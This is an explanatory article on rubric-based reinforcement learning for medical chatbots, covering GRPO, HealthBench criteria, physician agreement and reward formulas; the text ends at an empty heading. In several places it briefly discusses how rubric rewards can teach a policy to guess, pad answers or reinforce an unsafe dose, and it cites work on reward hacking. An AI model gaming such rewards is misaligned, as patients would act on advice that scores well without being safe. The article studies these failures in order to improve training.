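# Rubric-based reinforcement learning for medical question answering and clinical advice

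## Why medical answers are trained with rubrics

Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a method of training a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on questions that have no single correct answer. For each question, a physician or another language model writes a rubric, which is a list of checkable statements about what a good answer contains and avoids. A grading model scores answers against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers began applying the method to health questions in 2025. The alternatives are to train on exam questions with known answers or on overall judgments of quality, and neither suits medical advice well.

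In a May 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 29% of Americans said they used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024 (WHIO, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). Over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, according to OpenAI's own analysis (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). Some people use chatbots to help diagnose themselves (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A habit the model learns in training, such as failing to ask a question that would have changed its advice, can therefore affect what many people do about their symptoms.

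### What reinforcement learning does to a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. At every step it uses billions of adjustable numbers to compute a probability for each possible next token. In the first stages of training, developers set these numbers by having the model imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model writes its own answers, a separate procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the numbers to make the tokens in higher-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward.

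At this stage, the policy can learn without being shown a perfect answer, as long as some of its own attempts are better than others and the reward identifies them. The method's weakness is that the policy learns about quality only through the reward. If the reward ignores readability, nothing in this stage of training keeps the answers readable.

A score of 0.6 may be poor on an easy question and excellent on a hard one, so the score alone doesn't determine whether training should make an answer more or less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation. The policy answers the same question several times, each answer receives a score, and the group's average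 replaces the prediction. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, by an amount that grows with the distance from the average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this distance the advantage, and notes that developers often sample far more answers per question with GRPO than with older methods because each answer's value depends entirely on the other answers in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, while *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which brought GRPO to medical questions, used 16.

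Developers vary the method. *DeepSeekMath* divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group, and it adds a penalty when the policy drifts far from a reference copy. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a paper on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, does neither. Its developers removed the drift penalty partly because it held back reward growth. That makes sense if the reward is trustworthy, but it also removes one of the limits on the damage a flawed reward could do.

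With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group gets the same score, because no answer scores above the average. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a more recent medical system, handles such ties by having a judge model compare the answers in pairs. It counts a verdict only if the judge reaches the same one with the two answers in reverse order.

### Answers with a key and answers without one

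Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and in the fields where it first did well, scores were easy to compute. In mathematics, software compares the proposed answer with a known solution, and in programming, it runs the generated code against tests. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) identifies these two fields as the ones where the approach has been most successful. Medical licensing exams can be scored in a similar way. Each question describes a patient and offers a handful of options, one of which is keyed as correct, so a short program can mark any number of attempts without a doctor's help.

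Suppose a parent writes to a chatbot, "My two-year-old has a temperature of 39.2 and will hardly drink. What should I do?" No answer key can list the one correct reply. One good reply might begin by asking how long the fever has lasted. Another might first list the signs that the child needs care now, then explain what to do at home. These two replies could have hardly a sentence in common. A third could give sound advice in nine sentences and dangerous advice in the tenth. *ConRub-Med* describes the general difficulty: answers to open-ended medical questions may be partly correct, incomplete, or wrong in ways that matter clinically, and there is often no comparably easy way to check them.

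The Baichuan team argue that skill learned from exam questions carries over poorly to medical practice. Models that do well on the US medical licensing examination often do worse at practical decisions, they write, because real consultations involve incomplete information, several rounds of questions and some tact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* objects that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce a policy that reached it in a way that would fail if the case changed slightly. Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts, so a policy can get full marks without learning to ask for missing information.

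Answer keys are still useful. The Baichuan team kept a stage of training on tasks with a single, definite answer before introducing any rubrics, and reported that this stage brought clear gains on diagnosis and treatment planning for complex cases. The complaint is that a key covers only a small part of what the parent needs.

### Overall ratings and preference labels

Developers already had ways to score answers that can't be checked against an answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and then gives each new answer a single score. A newer shortcut skips the human comparisons and has a strong language model rate each answer, say from 1 to 10. Unlike an answer key, both approaches work on any question.

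Overall scores and preference labels both reduce an answer to a single verdict. If a reply to a parent gets 6 out of 10, nobody can tell whether it lost four points for omitting the danger signs or for a brusque tone. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call such scores opaque for this reason. Reward models trained on preference labels also tend to learn surface features such as length and formatting, along with the labellers' biases, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, and they need large numbers of comparisons. A policy trained against such a reward model may learn to write longer answers, whether or not the extra length helps anyone.

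GRPO takes one number per answer, so a rubric's verdicts are combined into a single score before they reach the policy, and the policy gets no information about which criteria an answer failed. The case for rubrics therefore rests on how the score is produced. The grader checks every answer in the group against the same stated criteria, and a developer can read afterwards why one answer scored higher than another.

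Some evidence suggests that the explicit list helps. Gunjal and colleagues gave judge models of different sizes pairs of answers to health questions, each pairing an answer approved by practitioners with a deliberately altered version. The judges rated both from 1 to 10, with and without the rubric. Judges of every size scored the approved answer higher more often when they had the rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. The test was fairly easy, since the researchers had planted the defects themselves. It is harder to separate two answers of nearly equal quality without planted defects, and GRPO constantly requires such comparisons because all the answers in a group come from the same policy.

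### One question through the whole loop

The word rubric comes from education, where teachers use written criteria to mark essays and other work that has no answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) borrows three levels of detail from that field. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, and an atomic rubric breaks the judgment into yes-or-no statements. Training on health questions relies heavily on atomic rubrics. Each statement, called a criterion, usually has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid.

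This example runs the loop for the parent with the feverish child, using made-up criteria and numbers and a group of only four answers. The policy receives only the parent's message. Answer A explains how to keep a child drinking. Answer B does the same and adds the danger signs. Answer C covers all of that and asks a useful question, but also gives a dose of medicine without knowing the child's weight. Answer D is a single sentence telling the parent to call a doctor.

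| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the child is passing urine as usual | +5 | no | no | yes | no |
| Names signs that call for urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +10 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Explains how to offer fluids at home | +5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gives a dose without asking the child's weight | −8 | no | no | yes | no |
| Score, as a share of the 20 points available | | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
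| Distance from the group's average of 0.40 | | −0.15 | +0.35 | +0.20 | −0.40 |

The grader, a separate language model, fills in the table. For each cell, it receives the conversation, one answer and one criterion, and returns yes or no. *MedSonor* (2026), a medical model that works with clinical audio, follows this pattern closely. It uses 8 to 12 criteria per request, weights them by clinical importance, and has each judgment cover one criterion. The policy in *MedSonor* does not see the rubric while it writes. If it did, it could simply work through a list of criteria that a real parent would not supply.

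Gunjal and colleagues used 7 to 20 criteria for each question. With 16 answers per question, the version of their method that checks every criterion separately needs 112 to 320 grader decisions per question, and their medical training set has about 20,000 questions. No panel of physicians could keep up with that, so a model does the grading.

Software then adds up the weights to score each answer, and GRPO uses the scores to make answers B and C more likely and A and D less likely. (*RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest variant, in which all criteria count equally and the reward is the share that the answer satisfies.) Answer C beats the average even though it contains a potentially dangerous sentence. GRPO in its basic form applies the same adjustment to every token of an answer, so the unsafe dose becomes slightly more likely along with the good question. Over many rounds this should correct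 itself, because an answer with the question and without the dose would score a full 1.0, but the policy has to produce such an answer before training can reinforce it. If the weight for the unsafe dose had been −14 instead of −8, answer C would have scored 0.30 against an average of 0.325, and the update would have made it less likely. A physician who chooses between those two weights is therefore deciding whether training reinforces answer C, probably without thinking of it that way.

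Gunjal and colleagues observe that an answer key is a rubric with a single criterion, that the answer matches the known one. A longer rubric can also give partial credit and account for several kinds of fault. The grader still sees only text, so the reward does not depend on whether the patient recovered.

### The turn in 2025

Researchers trained models on written criteria before applying the method to medicine. Shan and Shao trace the method to Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a model judged answers against a fixed set of principles, and to Rule Based Rewards in 2024, which turned short written rules into rewards for safe behaviour. Both used general criteria, but each health question needs its own, because a reply about a toddler's fever must cover very different things from a reply about insulin. When Gunjal and colleagues tried one generic list for every question, it did worse than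 rubrics for individual questions because it missed what each question required.

Model developers had few physician-written rubrics of that sort to train on. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of 5,000 realistic health conversations in which a model grades answers against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI did this partly because the exams had stopped being informative. Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford programme on evaluating medical AI, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that models were scoring close to 100% on the usual multiple-choice tests. HealthBench was designed to measure models, but because it gives any answer a numerical score, it can also serve as a reward in training.

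Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI took that step in July 2025. They had GPT-4o write rubrics from reference answers, used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. On HealthBench, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings alone. Baichuan-M2, a much larger model, followed in September. Its reinforcement learning had three stages: questions with definite answers, then rubrics for single replies, then conversations with a simulated patient, in which a rubric generator wrote new criteria as the dialogue went on.

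The systems of 2026 keep the basic loop and mostly try to improve individual parts of it. *ConRub-Med* starts from the problem that rubrics physicians write or check have strong clinical grounding, but involving an expert in every question is expensive. *MedSonor* has one model draft the criteria and a second remove those that are redundant or logically inverted.

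## How physicians turn good advice into criteria

OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in its HealthBench benchmark. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Some conversations are with members of the public and others are with health professionals, and OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, Fierce Healthcare reported.

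The conversations fall into seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, lists the number in each. The largest are global health, where advice has to suit local resources (1,097), and responding under uncertainty (1,071). The next three are communication tailored to the user's expertise (919), context-seeking, or asking for missing information that would change the advice (594), and emergency referrals (482). The smallest are health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes (477), and response depth, or how much detail to give (360).

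OpenAI also sorted the criteria into five axes by the quality each criterion measures. The shares below come from Inspect Evals, and the definitions come from *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which used the benchmark to test a medical assistant.

| Axis | Share of criteria | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% | Whether the answer includes the essential information, such as risks and next steps |
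| Accuracy | 33% | Correct facts, and a signal of uncertainty where the evidence is unclear |
| Context awareness | 16% | Fit with the user's role, region and earlier messages, and clarifying questions where necessary |
| Communication quality | 8% | Clear structure and suitable vocabulary |
| Instruction following | 4% | Keeping to the requested format or scope without a loss of safety |

HealthBench has no axis for safety. A missing warning would probably count under completeness and a wrong dose under accuracy, so a model's scores on the five axes don't directly measure how safe its answers are. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues started from similar axes when they designed a rubric for human assessors (*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, 2026). Their panel of 23 experts found the axes too broad and gave safety, uncertainty, empathy and coerciveness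 separate headings.

Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 of them, called consensus criteria, recur across 3,671 conversations. They describe important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, in areas such as emergency referral and context-seeking. A consensus criterion must be general enough to fit hundreds of different patients, whereas a criterion for one conversation can name a drug or a symptom. Because each consensus criterion is reused, researchers can study how physicians apply the same sentence to many answers.

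### From a clinical aim to a checkable sentence

To write a criterion, a physician has to describe good advice as something visible in the text of the answer. Accuracy is the easiest quality to describe this way. In one HealthBench rubric, an answer about psoriasis earns points for recommending clobetasol, a potent steroid, and a grader only has to find the recommendation. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), a study of how well HealthBench suits Japanese practice, calls this criterion dangerous because clobetasol is a prescription-only drug and it rewards using the drug without supervision. The criterion covers only the choice of drug, while a doctor who prescribes it also decides how the patient should use it and when to stop.

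A safety criterion can pair a danger sign with an action, so that the grader can look for both. In a HealthBench conversation about leg cramps, an answer earns 10 points for telling the user to get immediate care if the cramps come with severe pain or signs of a blood clot in a deep vein. However, a warning in the last line of a long reply earns the same points as one at the top, and the answer doesn't have to say where the user should go.

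The scoring guide in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) is stricter. An answer gets top marks on emergencies only if the advice to seek care is prominent, unambiguous and specific about the level of care. Assessors accept any route that meets the patient's clinical needs and don't require a particular phrase. A confirmed failure on a critical safety requirement also triggers a separate flag, which good marks elsewhere can't cancel. In HealthBench's total, by contrast, an answer that omits the warning about a clot can make up the lost points on other criteria.

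The leg-cramps rubric also contains a mistake, which clinicians found while revising HealthBench for use in Japan. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that the physicians had added a 10-point penalty for omitting the same advice that earned 10 points. Including or omitting that advice therefore changed the total by 20 points, twice the limit for a single criterion. The Japanese reviewers deleted the penalty. In another rubric, the points had the wrong sign, so answers lost points for behaviour the physicians wanted, and the reviewers changed the value to +8. *JHealthBench-L* gives only one example of each defect, too few to tell how common they are.

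A context-seeking criterion modelled on HealthBench's might be "Asks how long the fever has lasted". This is easy to check, but a reply meets it whether it opens with the question or puts it at the end of a list of twelve, and even if the parent has already mentioned the duration. The physician could also require the reply to explain how the duration changes the advice, but then the criterion has two parts, and a grader has to decide how to score a reply that meets only one.

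Criteria about communication tend to rely on the grader's own judgment. In a HealthBench rubric for someone who asks whether to do squats daily, one criterion reads, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." and carries −7 points. The author evidently meant to add examples. The Japanese version, "uses overly technical terms", is complete, but the grader still has to decide how many technical terms are too many for the person asking. A physiotherapist and a teenager could ask the same question and need different vocabulary.

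Physicians can narrow these gaps by writing more and longer criteria, but their time is expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led from Google, point out that a fixed set of conversations like HealthBench's also can't cover every unusual case. For their alternative, RubricsTree, experts reviewed 4,000 real user queries and curated just over 100 yes-or-no criteria. A model then picks the criteria relevant to each new question. Developers who want criteria written for each question have found other ways to save physicians' time.

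### Physicians revise a model's drafts

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians correct rubrics instead of writing them from scratch. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Ant Group, started with 103,575 questions that already had pairs of answers from different models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical questions. Three physicians independently chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority's choice became the label.

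GPT-5.1 then received the question, both answers and the label, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. The prompt required each criterion to be checkable, self-contained and in "positive, additive form", meaning it describes something that earns credit. To discourage an unsafe dose, for example, the model has to write a criterion such as "avoids giving a dose without asking the child's weight". An answer with the unsafe dose doesn't earn those points, but it keeps the points it earned on other criteria.

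One physician reviewed each draft, flagging incorrect criteria, clarifying vague ones and pointing out omissions. A second physician checked the changes. If the two agreed, the rubric was finished. Otherwise, it went back for another round. About 75% of the rubrics needed one round, 15% needed two and 9% needed three.

The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, at $24 an hour. Each rubric took about five and a half minutes and cost about $2.16. Even if those hours cover only the reviewing and checking, and not the choice between answers, each pass took about two minutes. In that time a physician had to read the question and up to 20 criteria, and probably the answers as well. At this speed, physicians can catch errors they recognise at once, but they have little time to look up a dose or think of something nobody has mentioned. Their revisions still seem to have been worth the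 money, since a model trained on the revised rubrics scored higher on HealthBench than one trained on the drafts.

Lyu and colleagues then condensed the finished rubrics into general principles intended for reuse, because many of the physicians' edits made the same point about different questions. With physicians' help, they defined categories for the urgency of a question, the kind of uncertainty in it, the user's expertise and the task. GPT-5.1 assigned each rubric to the categories it reflected. Within each category, software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and GPT-5.1 summarised each group of roughly 60 in one sentence. The team repeated this up to three times, until a short list remained for physicians to edit. The final list had 119 principles.

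| Basis for sorting | Categories | Principles | Gist of one principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Not an emergency; possible emergency that depends on missing details; emergency | 13 | Explain calmly that the problem may be serious, give next steps in order, and say when and where to seek care |
| Uncertainty | Enough information; details the user could supply; details that require an examination or test | 8 | Admit the limits of remote advice, avoid a firm diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more |
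| User expertise | Layperson; professional | 10 | Follow the user's instructions on language, format and length |
| Task | 21 types, such as medication safety, test results and insurance | 88 | Distinguish legal requirements from common industry practice |

To write a rubric for a new question, GPT-5.1 first assigns it to categories. It would probably classify the question about the feverish child as a possible emergency, asked by a layperson, the parent, who could supply more details. GPT-5.1 then collects the matching principles, 22.9 on average, and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria for that question. The team produced rubrics for another 16,872 questions this way, without a physician writing any.

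The principles describe how to behave and contain few medical facts. A principle may require the answer to include when to seek care, but it doesn't specify how many hours a two-year-old can safely go without passing urine. If the finished criterion gives a number, it comes from GPT-5.1. Physicians have therefore approved the general requirements in these rubrics but not the clinical details, which a parent would act on.

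### Physicians select criteria and a model learns to write them

The Baichuan team first had language models write rubrics without experts. *Baichuan-M2* reports that these rubrics were too similar from case to case and that some missed the main points. In the new process, medical experts decide which qualities matter for each kind of task. These qualities, which the paper calls dimensions, include diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questions asked of the patient, and empathy. A language model writes many candidate criteria for each dimension, and Baichuan's clinical experts select the ones that suit the case and give each a whole-number weight from −10 to +10.

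Language models then expand this expert-approved set into a much larger one, which the developers use to train a separate model, the rubric generator. They also train the generator on mathematics, programming and complicated instructions to make it more logical and adaptable. It has to run with little compute because it works during the simulated consultations. In *ClinAlign*, two physicians approved all 7,034 rubrics, whereas Baichuan's experts approve the examples from which the generator learns, and nobody could check each criterion it writes during training.

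The evidence that the generator writes the criteria experts would want is a test on 100 cases. Experts selected the most suitable criteria from a set of model-written candidates, the generator wrote its own criteria for the same cases, and GPT-4.1 compared the two. The reported agreement was 92.7%. GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension, even if their wording differed. The developers chose this standard because they wanted rubrics that guide the policy and thought matching the experts' wording was unnecessary.

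However, two criteria on the same dimension can require different medical advice. Suppose the expert's criterion requires an answer to tell the parent to seek care if the child has passed no urine for 8 hours, while the generator's sets the limit at 24 hours. An answer that says 24 hours would fail the first and meet the second. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which describes another system for training on health rubrics, uses a similarly loose rule to match specific criteria with general ones. In its example, a criterion about urgent care for danger signs matches one about sending patients with chest pain or shortness of breath to the emergency department. This kind of matching is reasonable for sorting criteria by topic, but it's a weak test of whether a reward favours the right answers.

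The 92.7% figure also doesn't measure whether the weights are right, and weights can decide whether training reinforces an unsafe answer. The experts chose from candidates that a model had written, so the comparison wouldn't have revealed anything important that all the candidates missed. The result supports the modest claim that the generator covers roughly the same topics as Baichuan's experts.

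### How far physicians agree

All these methods treat physicians' judgment as the standard, so it matters how often physicians agree. In *ClinAlign*, the three physicians were unanimous about the better answer in 55.2% of cases and split two to one in the rest, so on average two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their kappa was 0.47, which Lyu and colleagues call moderate, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

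The original datasets had labels, mostly from ordinary users, and the physicians agreed with those labels only 60% to 64% of the time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences. Those differences probably explain some of it, but two physicians also disagree 30% of the time, so most of the disagreement would remain if a second physician replaced the user.

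These figures concern a choice between whole answers. A yes-or-no criterion ought to be easier to agree on, and the best evidence comes from a test in which 186 of HealthBench's physicians judged whether answers met the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments, covering 29,511 combinations of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did that at random would disagree on about 35%. The physicians therefore did better than chance, but not by a wide margin, on criteria that OpenAI had chosen for strong agreement. They may well disagree more about the thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

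Most of the variation in the judgments, 81.8%, depended on the particular case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between individual physicians for only 2.4%, so the disagreement doesn't come mainly from some physicians grading more strictly than others. Some of the case-specific variation may be inconsistency, since a physician might judge the same answer differently on another day, but this can't be measured because no physician in the data judged the same case twice.

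Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the user had left out details or written something ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medical question itself had no settled answer, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). Physicians can apparently agree on how to talk about an open medical question, but they disagree more often about what to do when a detail is missing, such as how long a child's fever has lasted. Disagreement was also highest on context-seeking criteria, at 30.0%, followed by emergency referral criteria, at 25.8%. Still, missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing details to every question would leave most of it in place.

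Narrower criteria may improve agreement. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.787 between RubricsTree's automatic verdicts and those of a separate panel of six experts, compared with 0.431 for an older system that scored answers against broad principles. However, the developers were testing their own system, and they measured how well software agrees with experts, not how well experts agree with each other.

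*Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, October 2026) describes a study by Cornelisse and colleagues in which even expert clinicians struggled to agree on whether AI health advice was acceptable. Fifteen clinicians rated 250 items on ten qualities, using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" or marking a quality as not applicable. Depending on the task, two clinicians gave the same rating only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When the researchers combined the two positive options into one category and the two negative options into another, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. They concluded that much of the variation was in how strongly clinicians approved or disapproved.

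Yesil's summary is therefore too pessimistic about most of the range, but partly right about the low end. At 59.3% agreement, two clinicians gave opposite verdicts, or differed on whether the quality applied, about four times in ten. The items also included generated images, videos and letters between doctors, so the figures don't measure agreement about advice to patients alone.

### What a majority vote discards

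In *ClinAlign*, a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Two-to-one votes decided 44.8% of the examples, or about 3,150. Suppose two physicians prefer a reply about a child's fever that lists the danger signs at once, and the third prefers one that first asks how long the fever has lasted. The drafting prompt includes which reply won but not the physicians' reasons, so GPT-5.1 may draft criteria that reward listing danger signs and omit the question, even if the third physician had a good reason for preferring it.

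The vote also discards information about how confident the policy should be. During training, an answer that two of three physicians approve can earn the same reward as one that all three approve. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of judgments so that developers can distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians would accept. In the HealthBench data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so any disagreement between them leaves no majority.

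A split vote can also mean that the question lacks details, since physicians disagree about twice as often when details are missing. A developer could add those details to the conversation or write a criterion that rewards asking for them. The developer could also give a criterion less weight when physicians are divided over it, although two or three votes give only a rough idea of how divided the profession is.

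## How a grader's decisions become a reward

Developers use several formulas to combine a grader's marks into the single reward that GRPO uses, but most of these formulas lead to the same training updates. The kinds of mark the grader can give matter more, because they can change which answers training reinforces.

For a criterion with a negative weight, "met" means that the answer has the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of this in its grader prompt. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the answer is concise, the correct mark is "not met". A grader that marks it "met" because the answer is good wrongly deducts points for verbosity. The same prompt says that an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion with several parts, but if the criterion lists items after "such as", one of them is enough.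 The grader marks the whole rubric in one call. Marking medical criteria one at a time instead changed graders' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### From marks to one number

Most of the formulas need only three totals. S is the sum of the weights of all the criteria an answer meets. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so each fault in the answer lowers S. P is the sum of all the positive weights in the rubric, and N is the sum of all the negative weights, written as a positive number.

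HealthBench divides the points earned, S, by the positive points available, P. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that loses more points than it gains scores below zero. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models on medical dialogues, uses S itself as the reward.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes the successor to Baichuan-M2, rescales S so that no reward is negative. S ranges from −N to P, so adding N and dividing by the full range gives a reward of (S + N) / (P + N), which lies between 0 and 1.

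Mahmoud and colleagues add the weights of the positive criteria an answer meets to the sizes of the penalties it avoids, then divide the total by P + N. If an answer earns G positive points and incurs penalties worth F, it avoids penalties worth N − F, so its total is G + N − F. Since G − F is S, the total is S + N, and the formula is the same as Baichuan's. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data every weight is positive, so N is zero and both versions reduce to HealthBench's.

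In RaR-Explicit, one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues divide the total weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight of all the criteria. This works only if the weights are positive, because a rubric whose penalties outweighed its positive points would have a negative denominator and rank the worst answers highest. They explain in a footnote that they avoid this by wording each pitfall criterion so that an answer meets it by avoiding the fault, and giving it a weight of +0.9. However, the pitfall in a sample rubric from their medical data is worded as a fault, "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast, with a weight of −1. If the grader received that wording with a weight of +0.9, an answer would earn credit for leaving the warning out.

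In the other version of Rubrics as Rewards, RaR-Implicit, the judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall, and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. Software rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This method needs no numerical weights or formula for adding up marks, but the rating doesn't show how each criterion affected it, as with any other overall score.

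### Four answers under each formula

This example returns to the parent of the feverish child, with a shorter made-up rubric. An answer earns 8 points for naming the signs that call for urgent care and 5 for explaining how to offer fluids, and it loses 6 for giving a dose of medicine without asking the child's weight. P is therefore 13 and N is 6. Of four answers, the first only names the signs, the second does all three things, the third offers only sympathy, and the fourth only gives a dose without asking the weight.

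| | Danger signs only | All three | Sympathy only | Dose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum, S | 8 | 7 | 0 | −6 |
| HealthBench's form, S / 13 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Shifted form, (S + 6) / 19 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| GRPO's standardised score, from any row above | +1.01 | +0.84 | −0.40 | −1.45 |
| HealthBench's form with each answer clipped at zero | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
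| Standardised score after clipping | +1.13 | +0.86 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The signed sum, HealthBench's form and the shifted form put the four answers in the same order. For a given rubric, P and N are fixed, so the three formulas differ only in the constants they add to S or divide it by. Subtracting the group's average removes any added constant, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does in its original form, removes any rescaling. All three formulas therefore produce the same standardised scores and the same updates.

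The raw rewards can still mislead a reader who compares training curves from different papers. For example, the sympathetic answer does nothing useful but gets 0.32 in the shifted form, solely for avoiding the unsafe dose.

All three formulas also reinforce the answer that contains both the dose and the good advice, and in this case a bigger penalty would not prevent it. With a penalty of −10, that answer would score 3, still above the group average of 0.25, partly because the penalty would also lower the dose-only answer's score and so reduce the average.

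The RaR-Implicit reward is not a fixed function of S, so it could rank the answers differently. A judge might give an otherwise complete answer 3 out of 10 because it contains an unsafe dose, or 8 because of its coverage.

Clipping each answer's score at zero does change the updates. The sympathetic answer and the dose-only answer both get zero, so training discourages them equally, although only one of them could harm the child. If every answer in a group scored zero or less, clipping would make them all tie, and the policy would learn nothing from the question. This is most likely early in training or on hard questions, when serious faults are common and learning which answers are worse matters most.

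Published HealthBench scores seem to have a floor at zero. Wang and colleagues list the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at exactly 0 on the 1,000 conversations of HealthBench-Hard, both overall and in all seven themes, but at 6.4 for accuracy. If the floor applied to each answer, the average could be exactly 0 only if none of the 1,000 answers scored above zero, which is unlikely. The floor almost certainly applies to the average, where it hides how far below zero a weak model scored but doesn't affect training. A developer who applied the same floor to the reward for each answer would create the problem shown in the table.

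### When the scale matters

The formulas are no longer interchangeable if the developer doesn't divide by the spread, as the Baichuan-M2 team chose not to. In the example, the gaps between answers are 19 times larger with the signed sum than with the shifted form. Across a whole training set, questions with long rubrics and large weights would then affect the policy much more than questions with short ones. *Baichuan-M3* justifies rescaling on the grounds that it keeps rewards comparable regardless of the number of criteria and the size of their weights.

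The scale also matters when developers add another term to the reward. *ConRub-Med* subtracts a penalty for very long answers, which starts at 6,144 tokens and grows to 1 at the limit of 8,192. Suppose the answer with only the danger signs runs to 7,168 tokens and loses 0.5. With the signed sum, its reward drops from 8 to 7.5 and it stays first. In HealthBench's form, its reward drops to 0.12 and it falls to second place. In the shifted form, its reward drops to 0.24, below that of the answer that offers only sympathy. A length penalty copied from one system to another can therefore have a trivial or overwhelming effect, depending on the formula.

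### Omissions and false statements

A yes-or-no mark can't distinguish an answer that leaves something out from one that gets it wrong. Suppose one reply to the parent doesn't mention fluids, and another says to withhold fluids until the fever breaks. Neither explains how to offer fluids at home, so both get a "no" and earn nothing for that criterion. The dangerous reply loses points only if the rubric's author foresaw the mistake and wrote a separate penalty for it.

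Rubric scoring can encourage the policy to guess. If a criterion requires a fact, the policy gains a point for stating it correctly. A wrong statement scores the same as leaving the fact out, unless a penalty covers the error. Without such a penalty, adding a claim raises the expected reward even when the claim is probably false.

*ConRub-Med* replaces the yes-or-no mark with three labels. Correct content earns +1, missing content 0 and wrong content −1, and the reward is the unweighted average over all the criteria, before any length penalty. Each criterion describes something a good answer should contain. The rubric doesn't have to list possible errors, because the grader looks for them. The grading prompt reserves "wrong" for errors such as fabrications, contradictions and false substitutions, so loose wording alone doesn't earn a −1.

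On a rubric with three criteria, an answer that gets two right and one wrong scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or 1/3. An answer that gets one right and omits the others also scores 1/3. With yes-or-no marks, the answer with the error would score 2/3 and the other 1/3.

Three-state scoring also changes when guessing raises the expected score. If the policy's claim has a probability *p* of being right, stating it changes the expected total by *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is positive only if the claim is more likely right than wrong. That threshold is still low for medicine, where a doctor would want to be far more than 50% sure of a dose. With a score of −3 for wrong content, the threshold would be 75%. With equal weights, a wrong dose lowers the total no more than a wrong statement about how common a disease is.

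A false claim on a topic that no criterion mentions could still go unpenalized. To catch such claims, *ConRub-Med* adds two general criteria to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one for whether the response is appropriate. Most of its rubrics have 12 criteria. In those, an error that changes only the factual criterion's grade from correct to wrong lowers the reward by 2/12, or about 0.17, however serious the error is.

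### When every answer gets the same score

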